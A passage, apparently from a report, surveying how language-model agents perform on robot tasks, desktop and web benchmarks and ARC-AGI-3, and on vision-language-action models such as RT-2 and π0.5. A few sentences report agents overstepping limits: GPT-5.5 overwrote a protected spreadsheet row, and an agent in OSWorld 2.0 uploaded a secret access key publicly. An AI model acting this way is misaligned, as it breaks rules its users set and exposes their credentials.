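Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a less controlled test, with a robot that Anthropic's models had not been prepared for. In August 2025, eight employees, none of them robotics experts, spent a day trying to make four-legged robots fetch a beach ball. Only four of them could use Claude. The employees had to connect a computer to the robot's camera and its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with a laser, and write software to steer the robot, track its position and recognize the ball. The last task was to have the robot fetch the ball on its own.

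The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. The biggest difference was in connecting to the robot, where the other team believed incorrect advice online and eventually needed a hint. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself.

Claude Opus 4.1, the model used that day, could not do the work alone and got stuck on the connection. Less than a year later, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) repeated the programming tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 and no human team, though a researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands.

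| | Time for the four tasks that both teams completed | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes | 1,136 |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes | 10,309 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone, average of three trials | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 1,045 |

The speed is impressive, but the people were beginners, and they struggled mostly with ordinary software work, such as choosing among several ways to connect to a sensor. Ilie and colleagues attribute the improvement to general progress in the models rather than a special effort in robotics.

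Opus 4.7 still could not fetch the ball. Its program positioned the robot behind the ball to knock it back toward the start, but could not control the ball well enough to get it there. People steering the robot by hand had managed this with some practice. They saw where the ball had gone, worked out how their last command had caused the error, and adjusted the next one.

A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that fetched the ball, so a missing sensor or an unsuitable robot can't explain Opus's failure. Its training data may have included too few programs of this kind, or it may have needed more attempts to learn how the ball reacted to a push. Ilie and colleagues think it very likely that current models would succeed with more time and better supporting software. That would suggest that Opus was limited by the number of attempts and the interface, but they have not yet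 reported such a test.

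## Web pages and desktop software as environments

Software lacks much of what made Project Fetch too hard for Opus 4.7. Buttons stay in place, and an agent that presses the wrong one can often go back. The planners are the same kind of model that struggled in simulated kitchens, so web pages and desktop programs show how well such models perform when the environment is easier to observe and control.

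Suppose a plan for a word processor includes the step "open the export menu". The agent has to find the right element, which might be labeled "Download as" and sit inside the File menu. It has to check whether the element is enabled, because many programs gray out such commands until a document is open. Then it has to send an exact input, such as a keyboard shortcut or a click 212 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 48 from the top.

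### What the agent receives

Agents usually receive the screen as page source, as an accessibility tree or as a screenshot, and each of these leaves something out.

Page source is the code that a browser turns into a visible page. It identifies elements exactly, so a program can act on them without coordinates. But it omits any text that appears only inside a picture, and two buttons with the same code may be impossible to tell apart without seeing where they are. The source is also very long. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024) describes a page with 423 elements whose source took up 186,490 tokens, compared with 1,445 for a screenshot. Developers often shorten the source to a list of likely elements, but the model can't choose the right element if the list omits it.

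An accessibility tree is a structured description of an interface that programs provide for screen readers and similar tools. Both websites and desktop programs can have one, but some programs supply a poor one or none. In *OSWorld*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that the raw trees in their tests could reach millions of tokens. They filtered out most elements and kept only the type, name, text, position and size of the rest. The filtered trees therefore have no field for details such as whether a box is ticked.

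A screenshot shows what a person would see and works with any program. It leaves out text scrolled out of view and windows hidden behind others, and it captures a single moment. The model also has to convert what it sees into coordinates. Xie and colleagues used screens of 1920 by 1080 pixels, so each click had about two million possible targets.

### SeeAct: the same plans with and without human help

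Zheng and colleagues measured how much performance a web agent loses when it turns written steps into clicks. Their agent, SeeAct, used GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. At each step, GPT-4V received a screenshot and described the next action in words, such as clicking the "Find Your Truck" button on a rental site. SeeAct then had to convert this description into an action (*e*, *o*, *v*), where *e* is an element on the page, *o* is an operation such as clicking or typing, and *v* is any value the operation needs, such as a date. Ordinary text processing could extract the operation and the value fairly well, so the main difficulty was finding the element.

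The researchers tried three automatic methods for identifying the intended element. In the first, GPT-4V stated the element's text and type, and a program searched the page source for a match. In the second, a smaller model picked the 50 most likely elements, and GPT-4V chose among them from a text list. The third drew labeled boxes around the candidates on the screenshot and asked GPT-4V for the right label. For comparison, people read GPT-4V's description and picked the element they thought it described.

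| Method of finding the element | Correct steps on recorded websites, range over three sets of 30 tasks |
|---|---|
| Search by text and type | 12.1% to 19.0% |
| Labeled boxes on the screenshot | 13.9% to 23.7% |
| Choice from a text list | 32.7% to 42.0% |
| A person | 61.9% to 65.0% |

On live websites, the agent completed 46 of 90 tasks (51.1%) when people found the elements and 34 (37.8%) when it chose them from the text list. GPT-4V wrote the plans in both conditions, so the difference estimates how many more tasks fail when elements are found automatically, though only roughly, given the number of tasks. People may also have guessed correctly what a vague description meant, in which case some of their advantage came from repairing the plan.

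In live tests by Zheng and colleagues, 44 of the 90 tasks failed even when a person found the elements, so something else went wrong, such as the choice of steps. These results suggest a more even split between grounding and other problems, although Zheng and colleagues call this kind of grounding the major remaining challenge.

The gap looks larger on recorded websites partly because each recording contains only one accepted sequence of actions, so a different route to the same goal counts as an error. With the text list, SeeAct completed 3.3% of whole tasks on the recordings and 37.8% on live sites, where it could take another route or correct a mistake. In one case, it identified an incorrectly formatted phone number and proposed a correction.

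SeeAct supports the interface explanation, since the same model's success depended heavily on how it had to indicate its choice. It also provides evidence for the coverage explanation. FLAN-T5-XL, a smaller language model fine-tuned on recorded web tasks, got 53.5% of steps right on new tasks at sites in its training data, 41.1% at new sites, and 38.9% in subject areas absent from its training. GPT-4V, without that training, scored 40.2%, 32.4% and 36.8% respectively when choosing from the text list. Fine-tuning therefore helped most at familiar sites. On live sites, the fine-tuned model completed only 8.9% of tasks.

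### OSWorld: real programs on a real desktop

Xie and colleagues extended this kind of test to a whole computer. OSWorld has 369 tasks in ordinary programs on the Ubuntu operating system, including a browser, an office suite and an image editor. Before each task, software restores a saved copy of a virtual machine and opens the necessary files. The agent can then complete the task in any way, because a script checks only the result, for instance whether the agent has deleted Amazon's cookies from the browser.

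Computer science students who had not used the software before completed 72.36% of the tasks, while the best model completed 12.24%. On tasks that involved several programs, the students scored 73.27% and no model scored above 7.56%.

| Model | Accessibility tree | Screenshot | Both | Numbered boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (tree) and GPT-4V (other inputs) | 12.24% | 5.26% | 12.17% | 11.77% |
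| GPT-4o | 11.36% | 5.03% | 11.21% | 4.59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.81% | 5.40% | 5.10% | 7.79% |
| Claude 3 Opus | not tested | 2.42% | 4.41% | 6.72% |

GPT-4 scored highest using only the accessibility tree, without a screenshot. The tree lists each element's position, so GPT-4 could copy coordinates that a model with only a screenshot had to estimate. But no input was best for every model. Numbered boxes around screen elements helped Gemini and Claude but hurt GPT-4o. Xie and colleagues suspect that the boxes add clutter on dense screens, such as a spreadsheet with a box around every cell. They also found that agents knew little about the features of particular programs, a gap that changing the input would not fix.

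Two years later, agents no longer needed the accessibility tree. According to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces official results for a later version of the benchmark, Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0% of tasks without it in August 2026, and the top agent of any type completed 90.2%. In 2024, the best model using only screenshots completed 5.80%. Part of the increase may come from a higher step limit, which was 100 for Fable 5 and 15 for the 2024 models. But extra steps would not let an agent complete 86% of the tasks if it couldn't find and click the right elements.

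### OSWorld 2.0: tasks that take people an hour or more

The original OSWorld tasks took people a median of about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, replaced them with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to submit an expense claim using rules in a PDF, receipts from email and bank records, and the employee's details from an earlier report. A new email may arrive partway through and change the claim. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user, played by another language model.

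The human reference is a time rather than a success rate. Two people worked through each task to confirm that it could be done.

A script checks each task's final state against an average of about 27 checkpoints. According to Epoch AI, a research organization, a task counts as completed only if every checkpoint passes, while the partial score is the average share of checkpoints an agent satisfies. In the June tests, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%, while GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% and had a partial score of 49.5%. Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified.

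Many runs appear to have ended well short of full completion, although the researchers describe completion as a "last mile" problem. The 20.6% of tasks that Opus completed contribute 20.6 points to its partial score, and the other 34.2 points come from the remaining 79.4% of tasks. On average, then, Opus satisfied about 43% of the checkpoints in a task it didn't finish.

### How the long tasks failed

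The researchers found that agents could generally click and write code well enough, with one exception caused by timing. On a hotel booking page, an advertisement kept moving. The agent correctly located the close button in its screenshot, but the button had moved by the time the agent clicked. This is an interface failure, and thinking longer before each click could make it worse.

Other agents had the facts they needed but failed to use them. In a purchasing task, chat messages changed the budget and the permitted suppliers while the agent was working, but it kept following the old rules. In the expense task, an agent read the account codes and checked the bank charges, then submitted a report with details missing. Less than 7% of the agents' activity was error recovery and repair.

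GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 tended to fail in different ways. GPT-5.5 often skipped the visible interface and edited the underlying files. In the purchasing task, it overwrote a protected row of the spreadsheet. Opus 4.7 relied more on the visible interface and left that row intact, but it missed an approval recorded in another program. Working directly with files can provide more exact information than a screenshot, but it can also bypass rules the program would have enforced.

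Task length doesn't fully explain how difficult a task is for the agents. By the researchers' thresholds, only 11.1% of the tasks that people could finish in under 30 minutes were easy for the agents, and 44.4% were hard. The hard ones often required quick reactions or checking an edited image or video by eye.

In June, no model in the researchers' analysis by task length completed a task estimated to take a person more than 163 minutes. The paper calls task length a "hard limit for current agents", which refers to the June models.

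### Scores in autumn 2026

Later results come from several organizations that used different versions of the benchmark. Steel collects them in a leaderboard, with notes on how each test was run. Snorkel AI, which helped create the benchmark, publishes a separate leaderboard, *Computer Use*. Full completion and partial credit need separate columns because some companies publish only the partial-credit figure, which is higher.

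| System | Full completion | Partial score | Source of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (June) | 20.6% | 54.8% | Benchmark's authors |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.34% | 62.72% | Snorkel AI, as listed by Steel |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta |
| Gemini 4 Argon | not listed | 69.2% | Google, on a subset of tasks |
| GPT-6 Astra | not listed | 72.6% | OpenAI, on a subset of tasks |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
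| Claude Opus 5 | 44.33% | 77.67% | Snorkel AI |

The best full-completion score roughly doubled after June, but the exact ranking means little. Snorkel AI's leaderboard lists scores of 44.33% and 77.67% for Opus 5, while Steel lists 31.43% and 68.31% for a Snorkel run of the same model at the same effort setting. The scores could differ because they come from different releases of the benchmark, since the August release changed both tasks and grading. The list also predates OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which launched on November 17, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

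### ARC-AGI-3: worlds without instructions

A model may already have read a great deal about spreadsheets and browsers. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a test intended to remove that advantage. The test consists of turn-based games on a two-dimensional grid, with no explanation of the rules or the goal. The agent has to try actions to learn what they do, infer what counts as winning and then plan. Later levels add new rules to the ones it has learned.

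The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people playing for the first time. *VISTA* (2026), a study of a visual harness for these games, describes the calculation. A completed level earns 100% if the agent matches the human action count, up to 115% if it uses fewer actions, and partial credit if it uses more. Unfinished levels earn nothing, and later levels count for more. Time and computing cost don't affect the score.

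The human baseline for each level is the median among players who completed it, so a typical person scores well below 100%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly in 2026. Under the Standard harness of ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. On the same day, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a second score for the model, 99.9%, under a different harness called the Provider Adapter.

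### Two harnesses, two scores

The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) examines Sol's low score. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to interpret the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI changed both settings so that the harness kept the reasoning and summarized long histories. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

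The Provider Adapter gave Astra the same two features. ARC Prize tested both harnesses on games it doesn't publish, at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores also come from different reasoning effort settings, maximum for 62.7% and high for 99.9%. With both at maximum, the gap is 36 percentage points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning.

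This is strong evidence for the interface explanation, because the model and games were the same and Astra solved nearly everything once the harness preserved its earlier thinking. Its failures under the Standard harness therefore didn't come from an inability to learn the rules. ARC Prize still considers the Standard harness a fair test, because it supplies all the information needed to solve each game and lets the model choose what to write down. On that view, part of the gap reflects weak note-taking, which a model might overcome without a new harness.

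The adapter changed both features at once, so we can't tell from the gap how much each contributed. The gap also doesn't measure progress from Sol to Astra. TNW reports that many people, including its own reporters, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. Under the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

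With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people, even when they eventually succeeded.

In a separate test with a code interpreter, Astra wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it built a program to find routes, added rules for combat and the patrols' movements, and checked its predictions against what happened. Earlier models had written programs for robots in much the same way, but Astra also had to discover the rules its programs depended on.

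Astra's training may have helped it with these games, even though it had no instructions for them. Developers can practice on the 25 public games and on imitations of them, and *ARC-AGI-3* warns that earlier versions of the benchmark became vulnerable as training data began to target them. The games are also much simpler than an office or a kitchen, because the same action in the same state always has the same result and each game has a fixed goal. ARC Prize says the result does not make Astra an artificial general intelligence.

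### Functions and packages that do not exist

A model that writes code can call a function that a library doesn't have or import a package that nobody has published. These steps fail because the environment doesn't support them, just as SayCan's robot can't follow an instruction to vacuum.

The same error occurs with SeeAct's labeled screenshots. Zheng and colleagues examined 100 cases in which GPT-4V had described the right action but picked the wrong label. In 54 of them, the intended element had no label, and GPT-4V made one up instead of answering that none applied. In the other 46, it recognized the element but matched it to the wrong label.

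OSWorld includes 30 impossible tasks, some based on real users' questions about features that the software had dropped or never had. The correct response is to declare the task infeasible, so an agent that always tries to act will fail these tasks even if it understands the rest of the program.

Invented names are usually easy to detect in code. A call to a missing function stops a Python program with an error that identifies the name, and the model can then look up the real function or, as in Code as Policies, write the missing one. Invented package names can be more dangerous, because if someone has published an unrelated or malicious package under the same name, the installation will succeed without revealing the mistake.

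A model may use an old function because its training data predates a change in the library. It may also do so because it has no access to the version installed on the computer, in which case giving it the current documentation should fix the problem without retraining.

### How software differs from a room

Scripts can often read the exact state of software. OSWorld's scripts can open a spreadsheet file and read every cell, while a robot has to estimate the position of a sponge from a camera image. But Xie and colleagues had to decrypt hidden account information to check some email tasks, and an agent restricted to screenshots sees much less than the scripts do.

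Software also reports many errors. A program that can't find a file usually returns an error, while a robot may need a trained detector to notice that it has dropped something. But error messages cover only violations of the program's own rules. A form will accept a valid account code entered for the wrong expense, much as the simulated kitchen accepted contaminated food.

Many mistakes on a computer can be undone, and a virtual machine can be fully restored to an earlier state, so an agent can practice without leaving anything to clean up after a failed attempt. Restoring the machine does not undo actions that reach other people. Zheng and colleagues monitored SeeAct to stop it from placing orders on live websites. In the OSWorld 2.0 tests, one agent uploaded a project containing a secret access key to a code-sharing site.

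Examples of software use are plentiful, and Xie and colleagues found tasks in forums, official guides, video tutorials and courses. But OSWorld 2.0 reports that complete professional workflows rarely appear in public, because they involve private data and a company's own tools. Most public material consists of introductory tutorials and help with isolated problems.

Uneven tutorial coverage could explain why, by 2026, agents completed most of the short tasks that tutorials cover well and fewer than half of the long ones. Task length could also explain this, since a longer task offers more chances to make a mistake or forget a requirement. Training an agent on complete professional workflows and then testing it on different workflows of the same length would help separate the two explanations.

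The broader comparison with robots has a similar problem. Models do better in software, where training examples are abundant, but software also provides clearer information, more precise commands and easier retries. Any of these could account for much of the advantage. SeeAct's comparison of familiar and unfamiliar websites is better evidence that training coverage matters, because the fine-tuned model had the same kind of input and available actions on both.

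Progress in software weakens one version of the deeper-limit explanation, that language models cannot tie plans to any environment outside text. If that were true, they should not have risen from 12% to about 90% on desktop tasks or learned the rules of unfamiliar games. These results are still compatible with a limit specific to physical movement and contact, because clicking requires no grip, balance or force.

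## RT-2 and its successors: training on robot data

If the coverage explanation is right, training a model on recordings of robots should help it handle objects. A vision-language-action model starts as a vision-language model trained on images and text from the web. Researchers then train it on recordings that pair camera images and an instruction with the robot's movements. The resulting model outputs movements directly, so it doesn't need a separate list of skills.

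*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "vision-language-action model" and the first such models. The robot data came from 13 robots that worked in an office kitchen over 17 months. It included 130,000 demonstrations, according to Understanding Robots, a robotics publication.

### Movements written as tokens

RT-2 outputs each movement as eight whole numbers. One signals whether to end the attempt, three give the change in the gripper's position, three give the change in its rotation, and one sets how far the gripper opens. Each number except the end signal selects one of 256 equal steps. If the gripper could move up to 10 centimeters in either direction per command (an invented figure), each position step would be about 0.8 millimeters.

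RT-2 uses tokens from two existing vision-language models, PaLI-X and PaLM-E, to represent robot movements. PaLI-X already had a token for every whole number up to 1,000, but PaLM-E did not, so RT-2 reuses PaLM-E's 256 least-used tokens. When the prompt asks for a movement, the model can output only these movement tokens, so every output is a command the robot can read. This restriction does not make the movement more likely to be useful.

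Training mixed web data with robot recordings. Some examples paired a question about a picture from the web with an answer in words. Others paired a robot's camera image and an instruction with the action the robot should take, written as numbers. Robot recordings made up about half of the mixture for PaLI-X and two-thirds for PaLM-E. Brohan and colleagues kept the web data so that the model would not forget what it had learned from it.

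### What the web data added

The main comparison was with RT-1, a much smaller model trained on the same robot recordings without starting from a vision-language model. MOO, another baseline, used a vision-language model only to mark the relevant object in the image. Each pair of figures gives success on easier and harder versions of a test.

| Model | Familiar tasks | New objects | New backgrounds | New environments | Average on new |
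|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 92% | 31%, 43% | 71%, 9% | 26%, 14% | 32% |
| MOO | 75% | 58%, 48% | 38%, 41% | 19%, 3% | 35% |
| RT-2 (PaLI-X, 55 billion parameters) | 91% | 70%, 62% | 96%, 48% | 63%, 35% | 62% |
| RT-2 (PaLM-E, 12 billion) | 93% | 84%, 76% | 75%, 71% | 36%, 33% | 62% |

RT-2 did no better than RT-1 on familiar tasks, but it succeeded nearly twice as often on new ones. The PaLM-E result needs a caveat because the model's original training included questions about robot images that could resemble the test scenes, though none of those examples contained movements.

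Another test used instructions that involved concepts absent from the robot recordings, such as moving an apple to the number 3 or a can to the person with glasses. The PaLI-X version succeeded 60% of the time, the PaLM-E version 40% and RT-1 17%.

The researchers also varied the training while testing on the same kinds of new objects, backgrounds and environments.

| Training of the PaLI-X version | 5 billion parameters | 55 billion parameters |
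|---|---|---|
| Robot data only, from scratch | 9% | not tested |
| Web data first, then robot data | 42% | 52% |
| Web data first, then both together | 44% | 63% |

The jump from 9% to 42% overstates the value of web data. RT-1 scored 32% with only 35 million parameters, so the 5-billion-parameter model was probably too large to learn well from this many robot recordings alone. The gain over RT-1 is a more cautious estimate, although the models also differ in size and design.

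### The movements RT-2 did not learn

Web training gave RT-2 no new movements. The model could learn from the web what a strawberry is and then pick one up with a motion learned from the robot recordings. It performed poorly at grasping objects by the handle, wiping with a towel, using tools and folding. A version that wrote a short plan before each movement could choose a rock as an improvised hammer, but the recordings contained no hammering motion.

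In another set of tests, a model trained to push blocks tried to push other objects. It moved to the correct pen, but the pen rolled off the table. It also pushed a banana too far from its center of mass. Brohan and colleagues attributed the missing skills to a lack of variety in the robot data and suggested that more varied recordings would help.

These results suggest that the coverage explanation has to treat recognizing objects separately from knowing how they move. Pictures and text from the web can supply much of what a robot needs to identify the right object, but they did not teach RT-2 how a pen rolls. The experiment doesn't rule out that web data could teach this, since it tested only one way of combining web data with robot data.

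### π0.5: half a second at a time

The largest RT-2 ran on chips in a data center and could issue only one to three commands per second. Later models are smaller and plan several movements at once, in a sequence called an action chunk. Physical Intelligence's first model, π0, has 3.3 billion parameters and takes 73 milliseconds to produce a one-second chunk, according to Understanding Robots. These models usually carry out part of a chunk before receiving new observations. A robot that uses the first 25 of 50 movements, at 50 per second, runs open loop (without adjusting to new observations) for half a second at a time.

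Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, added a step in which the model names its next subtask before moving:

π(a, ℓ̂ | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, ℓ̂) · π(ℓ̂ | o, ℓ)

Here o is what the robot observes, ℓ is the request, ℓ̂ is the subtask and a is the action chunk. For the request "clean the kitchen", the model might first write "pick up the plate" and then generate movements for that subtask. A smaller network inside the model, the action expert, refines random numbers into a smooth action chunk in ten steps. Unlike SayCan's language model, π0.5 uses camera images to choose both the subtask and the movements.

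The researchers compared different ways of choosing the subtasks while π0.5 produced the movements. GPT-4, which received a description of the task and a list of common subtask labels, did worst. π0.5's own choices did best, slightly better than a human expert's. This suggests that planning also benefits from robot data. But π0.5 had trained on those labels together with the corresponding movements, so its advantage may come as much from choosing labels that worked well with its own movement policy as from better knowledge of the tasks.

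### More homes with the same amount of data

π0.5 learned from about 400 hours of recordings of wheeled robots with two arms, made in about 100 homes. These supplied only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest came from other robots, the web and examples of dividing a task into subtasks.

Black and colleagues trained models on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, giving each model the same number of distinct examples to separate the effect of variety from that of volume. They tested the models in mock homes absent from the training data and measured task progress, roughly the share of steps completed. A robot that puts half the dishes in the sink gets about 50%, so it can have a high average without finishing most tasks.

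Progress generally rose with the number of locations. The model trained on 104 locations did about as well as one trained on recordings from the test homes. Since the number of examples stayed the same, the improvement came from variety. This is some of the best evidence for the coverage explanation.

Models trained without the other data did much worse, even if they had trained in the test homes. Removing recordings of other robots reduced progress on household tasks, while removing web data made no clear difference. Web data did help in a separate test where the robot had to pick up a named object of a kind missing from the robot recordings. This fits the division seen in RT-2.

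Black and colleagues also tested π0.5 in three real homes, where it put away dishes and laundry about as well as it had in the mock homes. It still had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, and its arm sometimes hid the spill it was wiping. At times it repeatedly opened and closed a drawer while putting things away.

Black and colleagues cite several earlier studies, including *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2024), as suggesting that simple skills like opening drawers can carry over to new places if the recordings cover enough environments. They doubt that this is practical for long tasks like cleaning a kitchen, because nobody could record every plausible situation, so they added training data from other sources.

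### π0.7: learning from bad attempts

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, extended this approach by training on human video, failed demonstrations and attempts by earlier models. π0.5's final phase of training had used only successful robot recordings. Imitating failures could teach a robot to fail, so the researchers labeled each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and whether the robot had made a mistake. When the robot is working, the prompt specifies quality 5 and no mistakes.

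Removing either the labels or the earlier models' attempts made π0.7 worse at tasks such as making espresso and folding laundry, most clearly in throughput, the number of successes per hour. This supports training on failures, though some of the earlier attempts came from expert policies, so the gain also includes what π0.7 learned from their successes.

The full system can also use pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. Another model trained on web images and video generates these pictures. They can show details that a sentence like "open the fridge door" leaves out, such as how to grip the handle.

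Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 folded a T-shirt with a type of robot for which it had no laundry recordings, and did about as well as expert human operators on their first attempts with that robot. They also report better results than earlier models in four unfamiliar kitchens and two unfamiliar bedrooms. Physical Intelligence ran these tests itself, and the researchers acknowledge that their training data is so broad that it is hard to say how new an instruction is. This becomes harder as training sets grow, because a skill that seems to carry over may already have been in the data.

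### The shortage of robot data

Brohan and colleagues wrote in 2023 that robot data was unlikely to match the scale of web data soon. Their main web dataset had about 1 billion image-text pairs after filtering, or roughly 7,700 for each of the 130,000 robot demonstrations. This ratio overstates the gap in individual examples because each demonstration contains many images. However, the demonstrations all came from one kind of setting and covered only a few skills, which the ratio doesn't reflect.

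Researchers have several ways to narrow the gap. Black and colleagues used cheap, fixed arms because they are easier to take into many homes than wheeled robots. People can also record movements with handheld grippers, without a robot. Simulation can help too. In *CaP-X*, practice in a simulator improved the small code-writing model's performance on a real arm. Engineering reduces what a model has to learn. The motion software in that experiment calculated joint angles that a vision-language-action model must learn to produce.

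Generalist AI has made the strongest claims that the volume of training data itself improves performance. In November 2025, it presented its GEN-0 model as evidence that models trained with more data and computing power perform better after later training on a task, according to Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026). For GEN-1, released in April 2026, the company claimed 99% success on certain tasks with about an hour of robot data for each, compared with about 64% for the previous model, as Robotics and Automation News (2026) reported. The company chose the tasks, so these scores are weak evidence of how the robot would perform in an unfamiliar kitchen.

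Researchers still disagree about whether larger models and datasets are the best way forward. *Bridging Language and Action* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a survey of robots that follow language, lists this among the field's main debates. The alternatives include hybrid systems and explicit models of how the world changes.

### LIBERO-PRO: moving the bottle

By 2025, many vision-language-action models scored above 90% on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, pointed out that LIBERO's test tasks differed from its training tasks only in tiny changes to objects' starting positions. A model could therefore score well by repeating movements from the training recordings.

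LIBERO-PRO makes larger changes while keeping each task possible. It alters how objects look, where they start, how the instruction is worded, what the robot has to do, or the background and lighting. Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, with 50 attempts per task.

Success rates fell from above 90% to 0% in some conditions, with the worst results when objects were moved or the task was changed. On the LIBERO-Goal tasks, OpenVLA and π0 scored 0% when objects were moved, and π0.5 scored 38%. Changes in wording, appearance and background had less consistent effects, so the widely quoted 0% describes the worst cases.

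Individual runs suggest why. In one task, the robot had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When a can of alphabet soup stood in the bottle's place, the arm picked up the soup. When the researchers removed the bottle, the arm closed on empty air where the bottle usually stood. The movement barely changed when they replaced the instruction with random letters. In another task, a model could put a bowl on a stove and turn the stove on separately, but failed when a single instruction combined the two.

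Zhou and colleagues discount some of the models' apparent robustness to rewording, because a policy that ignores its instruction would also appear to handle rewording perfectly. They also describe the models as highly sensitive to paraphrasing, which is hard to reconcile with the random-letter result unless the effect differs between models or tasks.

Some of these tests set an impossible task. A robot told to fetch a missing bottle should stop or ask, but the training recordings show only successful fetches, and the policy may have no way to report a problem. If so, grasping at air is partly a failure of the interface. The test with the moved bottle is stronger evidence, because the task was still possible and the robot could see the bottle.

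Other researchers have since adopted the benchmark, including Fu and colleagues, who used it to compare CaP-Agent0 with π0.5. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) reports results for each kind of change separately, since an average could hide that a policy copes with new colors but fails when an object moves. Trained policies also have low scores on RoboDojo, a newer simulated benchmark. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 40 succeeded 19.34% of the time and π0.5 6.91%, compared with 22.48% for the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra.

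### Thin coverage or a failure to learn the task

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models memorized movements instead of understanding the tasks. That may be accurate, but it doesn't explain why the models did so.

Suppose a training set has 50 recordings of one table. The instruction is always to put the salad dressing in the basket, and the bottle always stands in the same place. At least three rules fit these recordings equally well: find the object named in the instruction, grasp whatever is in the usual place, or repeat the usual movement. Training rewards a policy for matching the recordings, so it gives no reason to prefer the first rule. Another 500 recordings of the same setup would not change this. Recordings with the bottle in different places would eliminate the third rule, and recordings with several objects and different requests would eliminate the second.

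On this account, the failure to learn the task came from too little variety in the data, not too little data. Ai and colleagues describe the same problem in their own data. If the robot always does the same thing in a scene, a model will often ignore the instruction there. They tested this by asking π0.7 to put trash in the bin for dishes and dishes in the trash, the reverse of what it had seen. They also asked it to move food from the microwave to the fridge, although they had only recorded food going from the fridge to the microwave. It did much better than their earlier models on both tasks. Black and colleagues found that π0.5 picked up the named object more often when its training data came from more locations.

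A critic could reply that a person who watched those 50 recordings would still reach for the bottle in its new position. The model had also seen many images and words from the web before its robot training, so it should have had some idea of what "salad dressing" meant. If it can handle only the kinds of change it has already seen, that would be close to a fundamental limit, because a home can vary in countless ways and more data would only postpone the next failure.

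If coverage is the main problem, a policy trained on widely varied scenes should need less additional data for each new kind of change than for the last, whereas if the critic is right, it should need about the same amount each time. π0.5's results in new homes favor the coverage explanation for changes of home, but those homes contained familiar kinds of tasks. LIBERO-PRO's results alone aren't enough to settle which view is right, because the benchmark tests policies on changes that LIBERO's own recordings barely include.

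### GEN-1.5: a new task from one demonstration

Generalist AI claims that teaching a model a new task has become easier. In August 2026, its *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* described a model that attempts a new task after receiving one recorded demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds. The recording goes into the model's 30-second memory, much as an example goes into a language model's prompt, and the model's weights don't change.

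Across ten tasks, such as opening a jar and taking money out of a wallet, GEN-1.5 succeeded 59% of the time on average. After ten small training updates on five minutes of recordings per task (about 50 demonstrations), the average rose to 83%. The company says earlier robot models typically needed tens of thousands of updates for a new task. It describes the tasks as simple and short and the success rates as modest, and says skills learned from a single demonstration fail more easily than those learned through further training.

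The demonstration can come from a person using handheld grippers, from the robot or from a simulator, even though the main training included no simulated data. In one case, the researchers supplied separate recordings of unzipping a pouch and taking money out of it. The robot unzipped the pouch and then took out the money, using connecting movements that appeared in neither recording. This kind of combination failed with the bowl and stove in LIBERO-PRO, but a single published example can't show how reliably the robot can do it.

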